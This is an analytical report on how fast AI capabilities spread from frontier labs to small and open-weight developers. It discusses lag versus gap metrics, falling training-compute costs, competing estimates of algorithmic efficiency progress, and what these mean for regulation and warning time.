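# How fast AI capabilities spread among many small developers, and how much warning that leaves

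## What it means for an AI capability to spread

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer sets by training the model on data. When one developer trains a model that can do something new, such as finding a certain kind of flaw in software, other developers usually acquire the same capability by building a similar model or obtaining a copy. Capability diffusion is the spread of the ability to build such a model or run one on one's own machines.

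Researchers also use "diffusion" for customers' adoption of a technology, which can be much slower. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides the path of an invention into four stages: a new method (the language model), products (a code editor with AI in it), early adopters (individuals who make simple apps), and wider changes in how people do things. He sees a "big gap between models and products". Some of the delay has little to do with what the models can do. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), freely downloadable models reach production use 12 percentage points less often than models sold as a service, and Mozilla attributes the difference to poor tooling.

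Slow adoption offers little reassurance about misuse, because an attacker needs only one working copy of a new model, while a hospital chain may need years to rebuild its routines around it. Attackers still need some time to set up, so *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes the date on which someone obtains a model from the date on which they can use it effectively.

### Who the developers are

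A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Only a handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, can afford to train one. They mostly keep the weights private and sell access to the model, which runs on the company's computers and answers customers' requests. A model offered this way is called closed, and its developer can monitor it for misuse, fix faults for all users at once, or withdraw it.

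Other well-funded laboratories release open-weight models, meaning they publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) follows about 1,500 of these models and sorts 24 of the organisations behind them by country. Thirteen are Chinese, including Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi). Nine are American and two are European. Google and OpenAI are also on the list because they release some open-weight models alongside their closed ones.

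Small developers are the companies, academic groups and individuals who cannot pay for a frontier training run. Most start from a model that somebody else has released, known as a base model. There are certainly hundreds of these developers. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* listed 817 open-weight models from 270 organisations in September 2026, and because it is a curated index, it leaves out most of what people upload. Alibaba says that others have made more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen alone (Fortune, 2026). A Chinese news account of a survey by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, puts the number at over 170,000 (凤凰网, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*, 2026). The two counts presumably follow different rules. Lambert and Brand, for example, count a derivative only if it has had more than five downloads, and they exclude copies that someone has merely repackaged to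 run on a home computer. These counts also don't show how many developers there are, since one person can upload dozens of models.

### The routes by which a capability spreads

In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier describes four routes by which models resembling GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, spread between organisations. An organisation may obtain a finished model, or it may obtain code, a dataset or an idea about how to train one.

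- Open publication: the original authors make the thing public, or allow someone else to.
- Replication: another group trains a model from scratch with the same architecture as the original and gets within 2% of its performance on the same tests.
- Incremental research: a group makes a fairly small change to an existing method and ends up with something as good or better.
- Multiple discovery: two groups arrive at the same idea or result independently.

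Open publication spreads a capability to far more people than replication does, because running a published model takes a download and enough hardware, while replicating one takes a large budget and a skilled team. Cottier thought in 2022 that hundreds to thousands of people could run a GPT-3-like model on their own set-up, though only well-funded companies and their partners had built one by then.

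Cottier left out leaks and espionage because they had not yet mattered for the models he studied. Capabilities can also spread through distillation, fine-tuning and theft. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which requires access to the stronger model but not to its weights. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, which can add a skill the base model lacked or remove a safeguard it had. Theft can give others a model before its developer has released it.

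Several routes are open at once, which shortens the delay. Commey assumes that each route has a constant chance per year of succeeding and that the routes are independent. The yearly rates then add up, λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + …, and the average wait is 1/λ. If each of three routes would take three years on average, someone trying all three at once waits one year on average. If a government closes one route, the average wait rises to 18 months. Independence is a strong assumption, since a shortage of chips would slow replication and distillation together. Still, the arithmetic shows why closing a single route may gain less time than expected.

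### Lag and gap

Suppose a closed model scores 100 on a test in January. An open-weight model first reaches 100 in May, when the best closed model scores 112. The lag is the time between the first model reaching a level and the first open-weight model matching it, which here is four months. The gap is the difference between the best scores of closed and open-weight models on the same date, which in May is 12 points.

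The gap and the lag can move in opposite directions. In the example, the closed leader gains three points a month, and the gap is the lag multiplied by that speed. If the leader speeds up to five points a month while the open-weight developers cut their lag to three months, the gap grows to 15 points, even though each level of ability reaches the open models sooner. A report of a widening gap and a report of a shrinking lag may therefore both be correct for the same year.

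The gap between a closed model and an open one also depends on how their test scores are compared. If the closed model gets 90% of tasks right and the open one 80%, the gap is 10 points and the open model fails twice as often. If the scores later rise to 99.9% and 99%, the gap shrinks to 0.9 points, but the open model now fails ten times as often as the closed one. The better measure depends on what the user needs.

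Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, turned this observation into mathematics. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending on computing power grows every year, with a developer on a fixed budget. Both gain from better chips and better training methods. Let P(C) be the score that a model reaches with effective computing power C, that is, computing power after counting those improvements. Each year C grows by a factor of b for the frontier developer and by a smaller factor a for the other. They call a measure "meek" if

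P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as the number of years t increases,

and "mighty" if the difference does not vanish. Any measure with a ceiling, such as a percentage of correct answers, is meek, because both developers eventually crowd up against the ceiling. If the score instead rises with the logarithm of C, the difference is t(log b − log a), which grows for ever. The boundary, for measures that have no ceiling and grow in a regular way, lies at log log C, an extremely slow rate of growth. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right, so the best possible result is 100%, and in the long run a cheap model will serve about as well. The other wants to hand over ever longer tasks and will go on noticing the difference.

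The lag behaves better in this respect. It depends only on the dates at which models reach the same level, so stretching or squeezing the scale does not change it, provided that better models still score higher. One consequence is rather odd. Let b be the square of a in the model above, and let both developers start level. The developer on a fixed budget then takes twice as long to reach any given level: two years for what the frontier developer reached in one, six years for what took three. The lag grows from one year to three, and on a test with a ceiling the gap still goes to zero. (The model leaves out distillation and any other borrowing from finished models, so it is no forecast of the lag.)

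The measured lag also depends on which dates are compared. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached a score and the release of the weights of an open-weight model that matched it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. Counting to 3 December instead gives 93 days, because 29 more days had passed. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer. The gap also changes in jumps because laboratories release models only every few months, and Mozilla writes that it "resets every release cycle".

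### Fixed capabilities and lead time

People who follow the frontier want to know what the best model can do now and who owns it. A different question is when a given group will have access to a fixed capability, meaning a set level of ability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that much confusion comes from mixing the two. Suppose a model needs a score of 100 in the example to help a novice attack a power grid. The date that matters is then May, when anyone can download a model that good. The closed leader's 112 does not change that date, although it may help the defence. Toner accepts, in some cases and to some extent, the argument that defenders can always use the newer model against attackers who have the older one.

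A developer can keep its lead forever even if others gain each of its abilities four months later. That may satisfy a company that sells the best model, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to keep a particular ability away from criminals.

Testers and regulators care about the delay because a release of weights cannot be undone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a hosting site can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but it cannot recall existing copies, and the developer cannot force anyone to install a repaired version. Any test, software patch or law that has to be in place before a dangerous capability is freely available must therefore be ready before the release.

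The lead time runs from when someone learns that a capability exists or is coming until people can use it beyond the reach of any safeguard. It can be shorter or longer than the lag. Suppose a closed model has a capability in January and people can use it without safeguards in May. If testers discover the capability only in March, they have two months left. If they had seen it coming the previous October, they would have had seven. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" when society uses it to build defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a related argument earlier. It argued that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so society should also prepare for capabilities that have already spread.

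### The 2023 list of examples

The speed of spread became an argument for regulation in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave three reasons why the most capable models need their own rules. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models can "proliferate rapidly" to people regulators cannot reach. For the third reason, it gave five examples, each with a time to proliferate. The table sorts the routes approximately, using the terms above.

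| Original model | What followed | Route | Time to proliferate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StyleGAN, Nvidia's generator of realistic faces | Nvidia published the model | Open publication | Immediate |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures | A group of researchers built and published OpenFold | Replication | About 2 years |
| GPT-3 | DeepMind built Gopher, which did better on many tests | Incremental research | About 7 months |
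| LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared with approved researchers | Users posted the weights online against Meta's terms | Leak | About 1 week |
| ChatGPT | Stanford researchers built Alpaca | Distillation and fine-tuning | About 3 months |

Anderljung and colleagues warned that the examples were "not necessarily typical", and the delays were not all measured the same way. StyleGAN's delay of zero counts from the day Nvidia released the model, in February 2019, although the company had described it two months earlier. Gopher's seven months end when DeepMind seems to have developed the model, but the public did not hear of it until December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3. DeepMind was also a leading laboratory, so its case is weak evidence about small developers. As a general rule, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that others reproduce or improve on a new result within one to two years.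 In 2026, Fogelson and colleagues described the delay before cheaper open-weight models catch up as often less than a year.

Alpaca is the closest example to what a small developer does today. Its makers fine-tuned LLaMA on sample answers from one of OpenAI's models for less than $600, not counting what Meta had spent on training LLaMA. They soon took the model offline because of concerns about cost and safety, and their attempt to recreate ChatGPT doesn't prove that they matched it.

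## The case that any given capability soon becomes cheap

Small developers cannot afford a frontier training run today. But the cost of training a model to any fixed level of performance falls every year, so a level that only a few companies can reach now will later be affordable on a much smaller budget. On this view, falling costs determine how fast a capability spreads. Even a leading developer that keeps its weights and methods secret may have a capability to itself for only a few years before others can afford to train an equivalent model.

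### The access effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this mechanism the access effect: over time, a given level of performance takes a smaller investment, so more developers can reach it. Chips perform more operations per dollar, and better training methods need fewer operations for the same result. If a developer spends i dollars, the hardware turns the money into f_h(i) operations, and the training method turns those operations into performance p:

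p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve from year to year, so the same p takes a smaller i. (The same improvements also raise what the richest developers can achieve, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect.)

The cost of training a model to a given level of capability can fall more than threefold a year. An image classifier that labels 93% of a standard set of pictures correctly cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, an average fall of nearly fourfold a year. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which works out to a fall of a little over threefold a year.

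Pilz and colleagues then imagine three developers: a frontier company, a business with a moderate budget, and an individual. An ability appears once a model's performance passes some threshold. The frontier company reaches that threshold first, the business later, and the individual last, although none of them increases its spending. The argument assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Dropping the last assumption strengthens the case, since a developer who can download a good enough model doesn't need to train one.

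### How long a small developer waits

Let C be the cost of the first model to reach some level, B a small developer's budget, and g the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the cost is C/gᵗ. The developer can afford the model when C/gᵗ = B, which gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. At that figure, the cost of training an equivalent model would have to fall 100-fold before a developer with $1 million could afford it. That would take about 4.2 years if costs fall threefold a year, 1.7 years if they fall 16-fold and 1.1 years if they fall 60-fold.

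The argument is strong because the wait grows only with the logarithm of the cost relative to the budget. Cutting the budget to a tenth adds a fixed period to the wait: 2.1 years at g = 3, ten months at g = 16 and less than seven months at g = 60. At g = 16, someone with $1,000 would wait only 4.2 years for a model that first cost $100 million. Likewise, a leader who spends ten times as much on the first model adds only the same period to everyone else's wait.

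Most published rates cover only the fall in the number of operations needed for training, not the fall in the price of each operation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the amount of compute hardware delivers per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Multiplying the rates by 1.5 to account for this shortens the waits to 3.1, 1.4 and 1.0 years.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling, that would undermine rules that apply only to training runs above a certain size. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that this compute falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year and warns that regulators would have to keep lowering their thresholds. Such rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

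However, the formula includes only the cost of computing. Pilz and colleagues note that large training runs also take skilled engineers, whom a small developer may not be able to hire. The formula also assumes that g stays constant for the whole wait, which is more likely to hold if costs must fall a hundredfold than if they must fall a hundred-thousandfold.

### Where the rates come from

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the threefold rate. It compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text, then fitted an equation relating a model's prediction error to its size, amount of training data and date. The compute required for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually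 round to three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of two to six times a year. That range matches this interval and is presumably the same result, so it adds no independent support.

The 2024 study is now mainly of historical interest. It covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, and not post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. Ho and colleagues also warned against extrapolating their trend too far. From 2014 to 2023, it implies a 22,000-fold saving, which they did not observe anywhere in their data. They saw no compelling evidence that modern methods would let extremely small models match much larger ones.

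The rates of 16 and 60 come from an analysis that the researcher Aaron Scher published in December 2025. Scher measured catch-up efficiency progress, which is how fast the training compute required to reach a given level of capability falls after some model has first reached it. The waiting-time formula requires this rate. It can differ from the rate at which better methods advance the frontier, because a follower can learn from finished models and knows that the goal is achievable.

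Scher used training compute estimates from the research group Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, then an average of ten benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. For every fifth point on the index, Scher identified the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The slope of the line shows how much the compute needed for that score fell each year.

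The rate at which the required compute fell varies widely between score levels. At 20 points, just below GPT-4's score of 21.5, it fell 8.6-fold a year, so a hundredfold reduction would take 2.1 years. At 30 points it fell 17-fold a year, at 45 points 30,000-fold, and at 50 points only twofold. The median is 16-fold. An average weighted toward the better-documented levels is 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. Scher's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

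Scher also compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it on most tests and used roughly an eleventh of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach the same performance would fall about 46-fold a year, but two models from one company are not enough to establish a trend.

### Objections to the fast estimates

One critic suspected that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 had produced the high figures. The critic argued that Meta and xAI had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next model at the same level was bound to look like a breakthrough. When Scher removed both models and reran the analysis, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought it significant that one or two models could move the average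 that far.

Grok 3 shows how the method can mislead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week later and reached the same level with much less estimated compute, but training methods had not improved that much in a week.

Each line also rests on only two to eight models. When Scher used only the most reliable compute estimates, the slopes ranged from 1.15-fold to 19,400-fold a year. The critic took this as a sign that the method doesn't work. Scher replied that the spread is a reason to distrust any exact figure, but that most of the results are still above threefold a year. That seems fair, but some of the gaps in the data push the results upwards. Four of the lines start with GPT-4 only because earlier, weaker models lack a score or a compute estimate. If a model trained with less compute reached the lowest levels first, those lines should be less steep. Scher also left out closed models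 whose compute is unknown, such as OpenAI's o1, which probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute.

Another problem is that developers tune their models to the benchmarks. Newer models are more likely to have trained on tasks that resemble the tests, and over time the test questions leak into training data. Scher accepted both points as important limitations. They matter for judging how fast capabilities spread, because a cheap model may match an older one's score without matching its ability.

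Another difficulty is that a model trained to reason at length can score higher without more pre-training, but uses more computing power every time it answers. In Scher's comparison, the newer Qwen model was far cheaper to train than the old one but wrote about seven times as much text to complete the index. Scher estimates that running the whole index cost $38 with the new model and $3.40 with the old one. Scher regards reasoning as a real improvement in method and doubts that the running costs would stop anyone dangerous, citing a study in which a successful software exploit cost about $24. The critic agreed that costs this small would not matter for misuse, but thought that running costs do matter for the hardest tasks models can do today. A small company that wants to serve thousands of customers can't ignore the difference, even though someone who needs one exploit can.

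Scher and the critic ended up with fairly similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 in September 2025, and both forecast how much less compute a model would need to reach 65 a year later. Scher expected a 20-fold reduction and the critic about 13-fold, though the critic thought the measure would overstate true catch-up progress.

### Distillation and the choice of method

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) had reached a lower central estimate with a different method, finding that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. The paper placed 179 models on a common scale of capability, estimated how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods and data. The fixed-recipe estimate is based on 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama.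 Depending on which generation is used, the yearly reduction is fourfold, fivefold or 20-fold, and the full range runs from no reduction to 50-fold.

They also dropped distilled models, which learn from a stronger "teacher" model. The compute count for a distilled model omits the compute used to train its teacher, so including such models makes training methods look better than they are. Scher objected that dropping them is the wrong choice for measuring catch-up, because followers will use existing models whenever they can. An estimate of how good training methods have become should leave distillation out, but an estimate of when a small developer can afford a capability should include it, as long as the developer has access to a teacher. A review of the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's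 training compute. One such step saves as much compute as three years of progress at the 2024 rate.

### Selection bias

The economist's objection is that laboratories choose how much data and compute to use with their own methods in mind. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, applied it to the 2024 study, whose equation treats all laboratories in a given year as having equally good methods. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, the equation credits the data with gains that came from the methods, and so underestimates progress. If laboratories with better methods instead use less data because they need less, the equation overestimates progress.

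Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study overestimated the rate of progress. In experiments that held the methods fixed, error fell with added data at an exponent of 0.37, much more steeply than the 0.04 in the study's fitted equation. Whitfill's first rough estimate is that the study overstated the rate about ninefold. The waiting time is inversely proportional to ln(g), so the correction would lengthen it from 4.2 years to 38, or to about nine if hardware also improves by a factor of 1.5 a year. Whitfill stresses that the two exponents may differ for many other reasons. Even so, one of the 2024 study's authors called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter.

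Whitfill thinks the problem affects almost every estimate from past models. It should affect Scher's less, because Scher records the least compute anyone has needed to reach a given score and doesn't have to separate the method's contribution from the data's.

### What range to use

The review in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a personal best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, including gains from post-training. Its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but notes that different approaches are all consistent with rapid progress, and suspects that much of the saving comes from better data. A large share may also come from a few methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, an effect that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found in experiments.

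The table shows how long the compute needed for a given capability would take to fall a hundredfold under each of the main estimates, not counting cheaper hardware. For the 2024 study, it gives the wider interval from the newsletter review, which reflects updated data.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Interval | Wait | Range of the wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | 4.2 years | 1.1 to 11 years |
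| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (95%, across model families) | 2.6 years | 1.2 years to never |
| Author's best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) | 2.0 years | 1.2 to 6.6 years |
| Scher, overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) | 1.5 years | 0.9 to 6.6 years |

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, still finds that estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. One and a half to three years is a reasonable central guess for how long a developer with $1 million would have to wait to match a model that cost $100 million, but plans should allow for a wait of one year or of seven.

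The wait also depends on who the developer is. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among ten major developers, the least compute used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. If each fall took a little over two years, the compute needed fell roughly 6-fold a year among the major developers and 60-fold a year with small developers included, a gap about as wide as that between published estimates.

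For the same compute, every major developer got better results than the typical small one, an advantage equivalent to 2.3 times more compute for DeepSeek and 60 times more for Microsoft. Improvements shared by the whole field reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.5 over the period. The 8,000-fold fall therefore describes the best result among a great many attempts, rather than what a typical small developer achieved. A typical small developer who needs ten times as much compute as the most efficient one will wait ten months longer at g = 16, and two years longer at g = 3.

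### Why the leader's advantage might shrink

Falling costs make old capabilities affordable. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) goes further and argues that developers on a fixed budget will eventually have models almost as good as the best ones.

Their argument starts from a scaling law, an empirical relation between training compute C and a model's loss L. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, so lower is better. For the best use of a given amount of compute they take

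L(C) = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above that floor, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

Two developers start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. Hardware improves by a factor g_h = 1.4 a year and methods by g_a = 2.8, and both developers benefit. One of them also raises its spending by a factor g_i = 3.57 every year. With A = 1070, α = 0.155 and C₀ for the starting compute, the difference in loss after t years is

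ΔL = A·C₀^(−α) · [(g_a·g_h)^(−αt) − (g_a·g_h·g_i)^(−αt)]

The difference starts at zero because the budgets start equal. It grows while the leader's extra spending still improves its model a lot, then shrinks as both models approach the floor. With these numbers, it peaks at about 0.20, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the date of the peak:

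t* = ln[ ln(g_a·g_h·g_i) / ln(g_a·g_h) ] / (α · ln g_i)

This comes to 3.3 years. With an older scaling law, which has an exponent of 0.057, the formula gives about nine years, which the paper rounds to "about 10 years". The peak comes sooner when methods improve faster. If both developers' methods improved 16-fold a year, it would come after 1.7 years.

When the leader's advantage over a smaller developer peaks depends on when the developer's starting budget was last enough for a leading model. The size of that budget does not appear in the formula. Gundlach and colleagues put this date at 2017 for $1,000, so the leader's advantage over a developer with that budget should have peaked around 2020. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost in 2019, they expect a peak in the early to mid-2020s.

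They call the period of large advantage a "governance window". While it lasts, governments can aim rules at a few large developers, and trusted organisations can study powerful models and design safety procedures before everyone has those models. A safe organisation that invested very heavily might gain more time for this work. They acknowledge that the same period also lets a small group accumulate power.

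Here too, the lag keeps growing while the gap closes. With the main parameters, the developer on a fixed budget takes 1.93 times as long as the leader to reach any given loss.

### How far the convergence argument holds

The argument assumes that both models learn to predict the same fixed body of human text. The loss has a floor because there is only so much to learn from that text. Frontier developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results, and they train on data written by other models. A developer can keep choosing harder tasks, so the model is no longer approaching a fixed target. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their conclusion holds for this kind of training. It had become standard at the frontier by 2026, which seriously limits what their analysis can predict.

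Loss is also an imperfect measure of capability. Only a few tokens in a large body of text depend on elementary arithmetic, so a model that learns the rules gains a useful skill but lowers its average loss very little. Small differences also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes five steps in a row only 33% of the time. When Gundlach and colleagues modelled tasks with several steps, the leader kept its advantage for longer. In a contest, such as one between an attacker and a defender, a slightly better model may win most of the time.

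Even a tiny difference in loss can be easy to detect. One formula gives the amount of text an ideal observer would need, on average, to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The result is about 13 tokens at the peak difference of 0.20, and roughly 220 tokens, less than a page, at the difference of 0.01 that remains after twenty years.

The paper's own data support the argument only in part. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best MMLU-Pro score overall with the best among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, and found that the two had converged markedly. But this comparison concerns the price of using a model, and a company that charges little for use may have spent heavily on training. They had no direct figures for training budgets, so they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute, and those results were inconclusive.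 The gap between small and large models appeared to be constant or growing, and it was largest in 2023 and 2024, a timing their model did not predict.

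## The case that computing power keeps the leaders ahead

The improvements that make old capabilities cheaper also make new ones possible. If a better training method lets a small developer match last year's best model, a company with a hundred times the computing power can use the same method to build a model with capabilities no earlier model had. People who stress the importance of computing power accept that old capabilities get cheaper, but they expect the largest developers to reach each new one first, and some think that lead will grow.

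### The performance effect

Any given investment buys a better model every year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Suppose the leader spends $100 million and a small developer spends $1 million. As long as more money still buys more performance, the leader's model is already above any given level of performance when the small developer first reaches it.

Small differences in performance can matter a great deal. A model that can barely write a coherent sentence is useless as a chatbot, while a somewhat better one can support a business. The developers with the most compute pass a threshold like this first and have little or no competition until others pass it too.

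Leaders also raise their spending. The costs given earlier for GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) imply that spending grew about 2.8-fold a year. In the waiting-time formula from the previous section, each year of such growth adds ln(2.8)/ln(g) years to the wait for a developer with a fixed budget. That is 11 months if costs fall threefold a year and four to five months if they fall 16-fold.

Developers also don't all have the same methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues think such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change companies. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which they can probably use more cheaply than outside customers can.

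The advantage fades on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader has almost nothing left to gain there. Even then, the leader may keep its customers by building its model into products they already use.

In Pilz and colleagues' own model, every capability still spreads. By the time an individual can afford what they call "Capability X", the leader can do far more, but the leader's better model protects people only if someone can use it for defence. That may be hard in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable predictor of protein structures may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker predictor.

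### Methods that pay off only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives evidence that the most important methods help large developers more than small ones, whereas the argument so far has treated a better method as equally useful to everyone. The paper tries to identify which inventions account for the 22,000-fold saving in compute that the 2024 study of language models implied.

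The researchers began with a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, a step inside each layer, made training 1.17 times as efficient, and newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate gained less than 5%. Multiplying the separate results for four components predicted a combined gain of about 3.4-fold, but replacing all four together made a difference of only about 1.3-fold.

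The team then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, at a range of sizes to compare them. In the latest revision of the paper, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at small scale and 29 times as much at larger scale.

This happens when the two methods have different scaling exponents. Suppose the loss above its floor falls as C^(−α) with the old method and as C^(−β) with the new one. A model that took C operations with the old method takes C/f(C) with the new one, where

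f(C) = k · C^(1 − α/β)

and k is a constant. If α and β are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the saving grows with C.

Another gain that depends on scale came from changing how developers split compute between model size and training text. They had followed a rule from 2020 that put too much compute into size. DeepMind showed in 2022 with its Chinchilla model that they should increase both in equal proportion. The benefit is small for small models and approaches tenfold at the largest scale the team considered.

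The latest revision puts the total saving at 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the saving from all the improvements together is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain the team expects from a decade of hardware progress.

### What this means for a developer whose compute does not grow

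In 2026, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* worked out the consequences of the paper's findings, using the higher numbers from its first version. For a developer whose compute grew with the frontier, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. For one who stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. At those rates, a hundredfold efficiency gain takes the first developer 3.7 years and the second 7.3. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, which a developer can make only once.

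Forethought suspects that the paper understates the effect. The paper counts mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network works on each token, as a constant twofold gain. One other study estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations, another estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, and both find that the gain increases with compute. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reinforce its successes, but it knows of no conclusive evidence for this.

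Large developers may also be the first to learn which methods work. The transformer's advantage was modest at small scale, so a laboratory that could run only small experiments might have overlooked it. Much research on model design has also gone into making very large training runs possible, for example by keeping them from failing partway through, and this research is of little use to a developer who can't afford such a run.

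For most small developers, though, the handicap is milder than it looks from these figures. In the convergence model above, 10²⁰ operations cost $1,000, so a run of 10¹⁸ costs $10 and a run of 10¹⁶ costs ten cents. A developer with $1 million can buy 10²³, about half of the 2025 frontier in the paper's first version, and so gets most of the benefit of the transformer. The worry is about future methods that help only near 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of the largest runs today.

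The model a small developer wants to match also matters. Switching to a transformer would help enormously in matching a large LSTM, but it does nothing to help a follower catch up with the leaders, who already use transformers. The paper shows that measured progress also depends on the baseline. The efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models grows 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. Past rates of progress may therefore overstate how fast the compute needed to match today's best models will fall. However, Scher's estimates in the previous section compare models from 2023 to 2025, long after the switch, and most still show the required compute falling more than threefold a year.

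The evidence for scale dependence is also rather limited. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the paper extrapolates to 10²³ operations from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10¹⁷. It adds that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily.

Small developers can benefit from better data as well. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tested seven model designs and seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. For models trained with 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text reduced the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and the newest design reduced it 3.7-fold. Selecting text carefully may even help small models more than large ones, because small models have less capacity to spare for low-quality text.

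Yet the combined gain in that experiment was only 1.57-fold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold saving would take ten years. If hardware also became 1.5 times cheaper each year, it would take a little over five. The experiment didn't test synthetic data, reinforcement learning or distillation. If followers catch up much faster than this, they are probably relying on such methods, and distillation requires somebody else's finished model.

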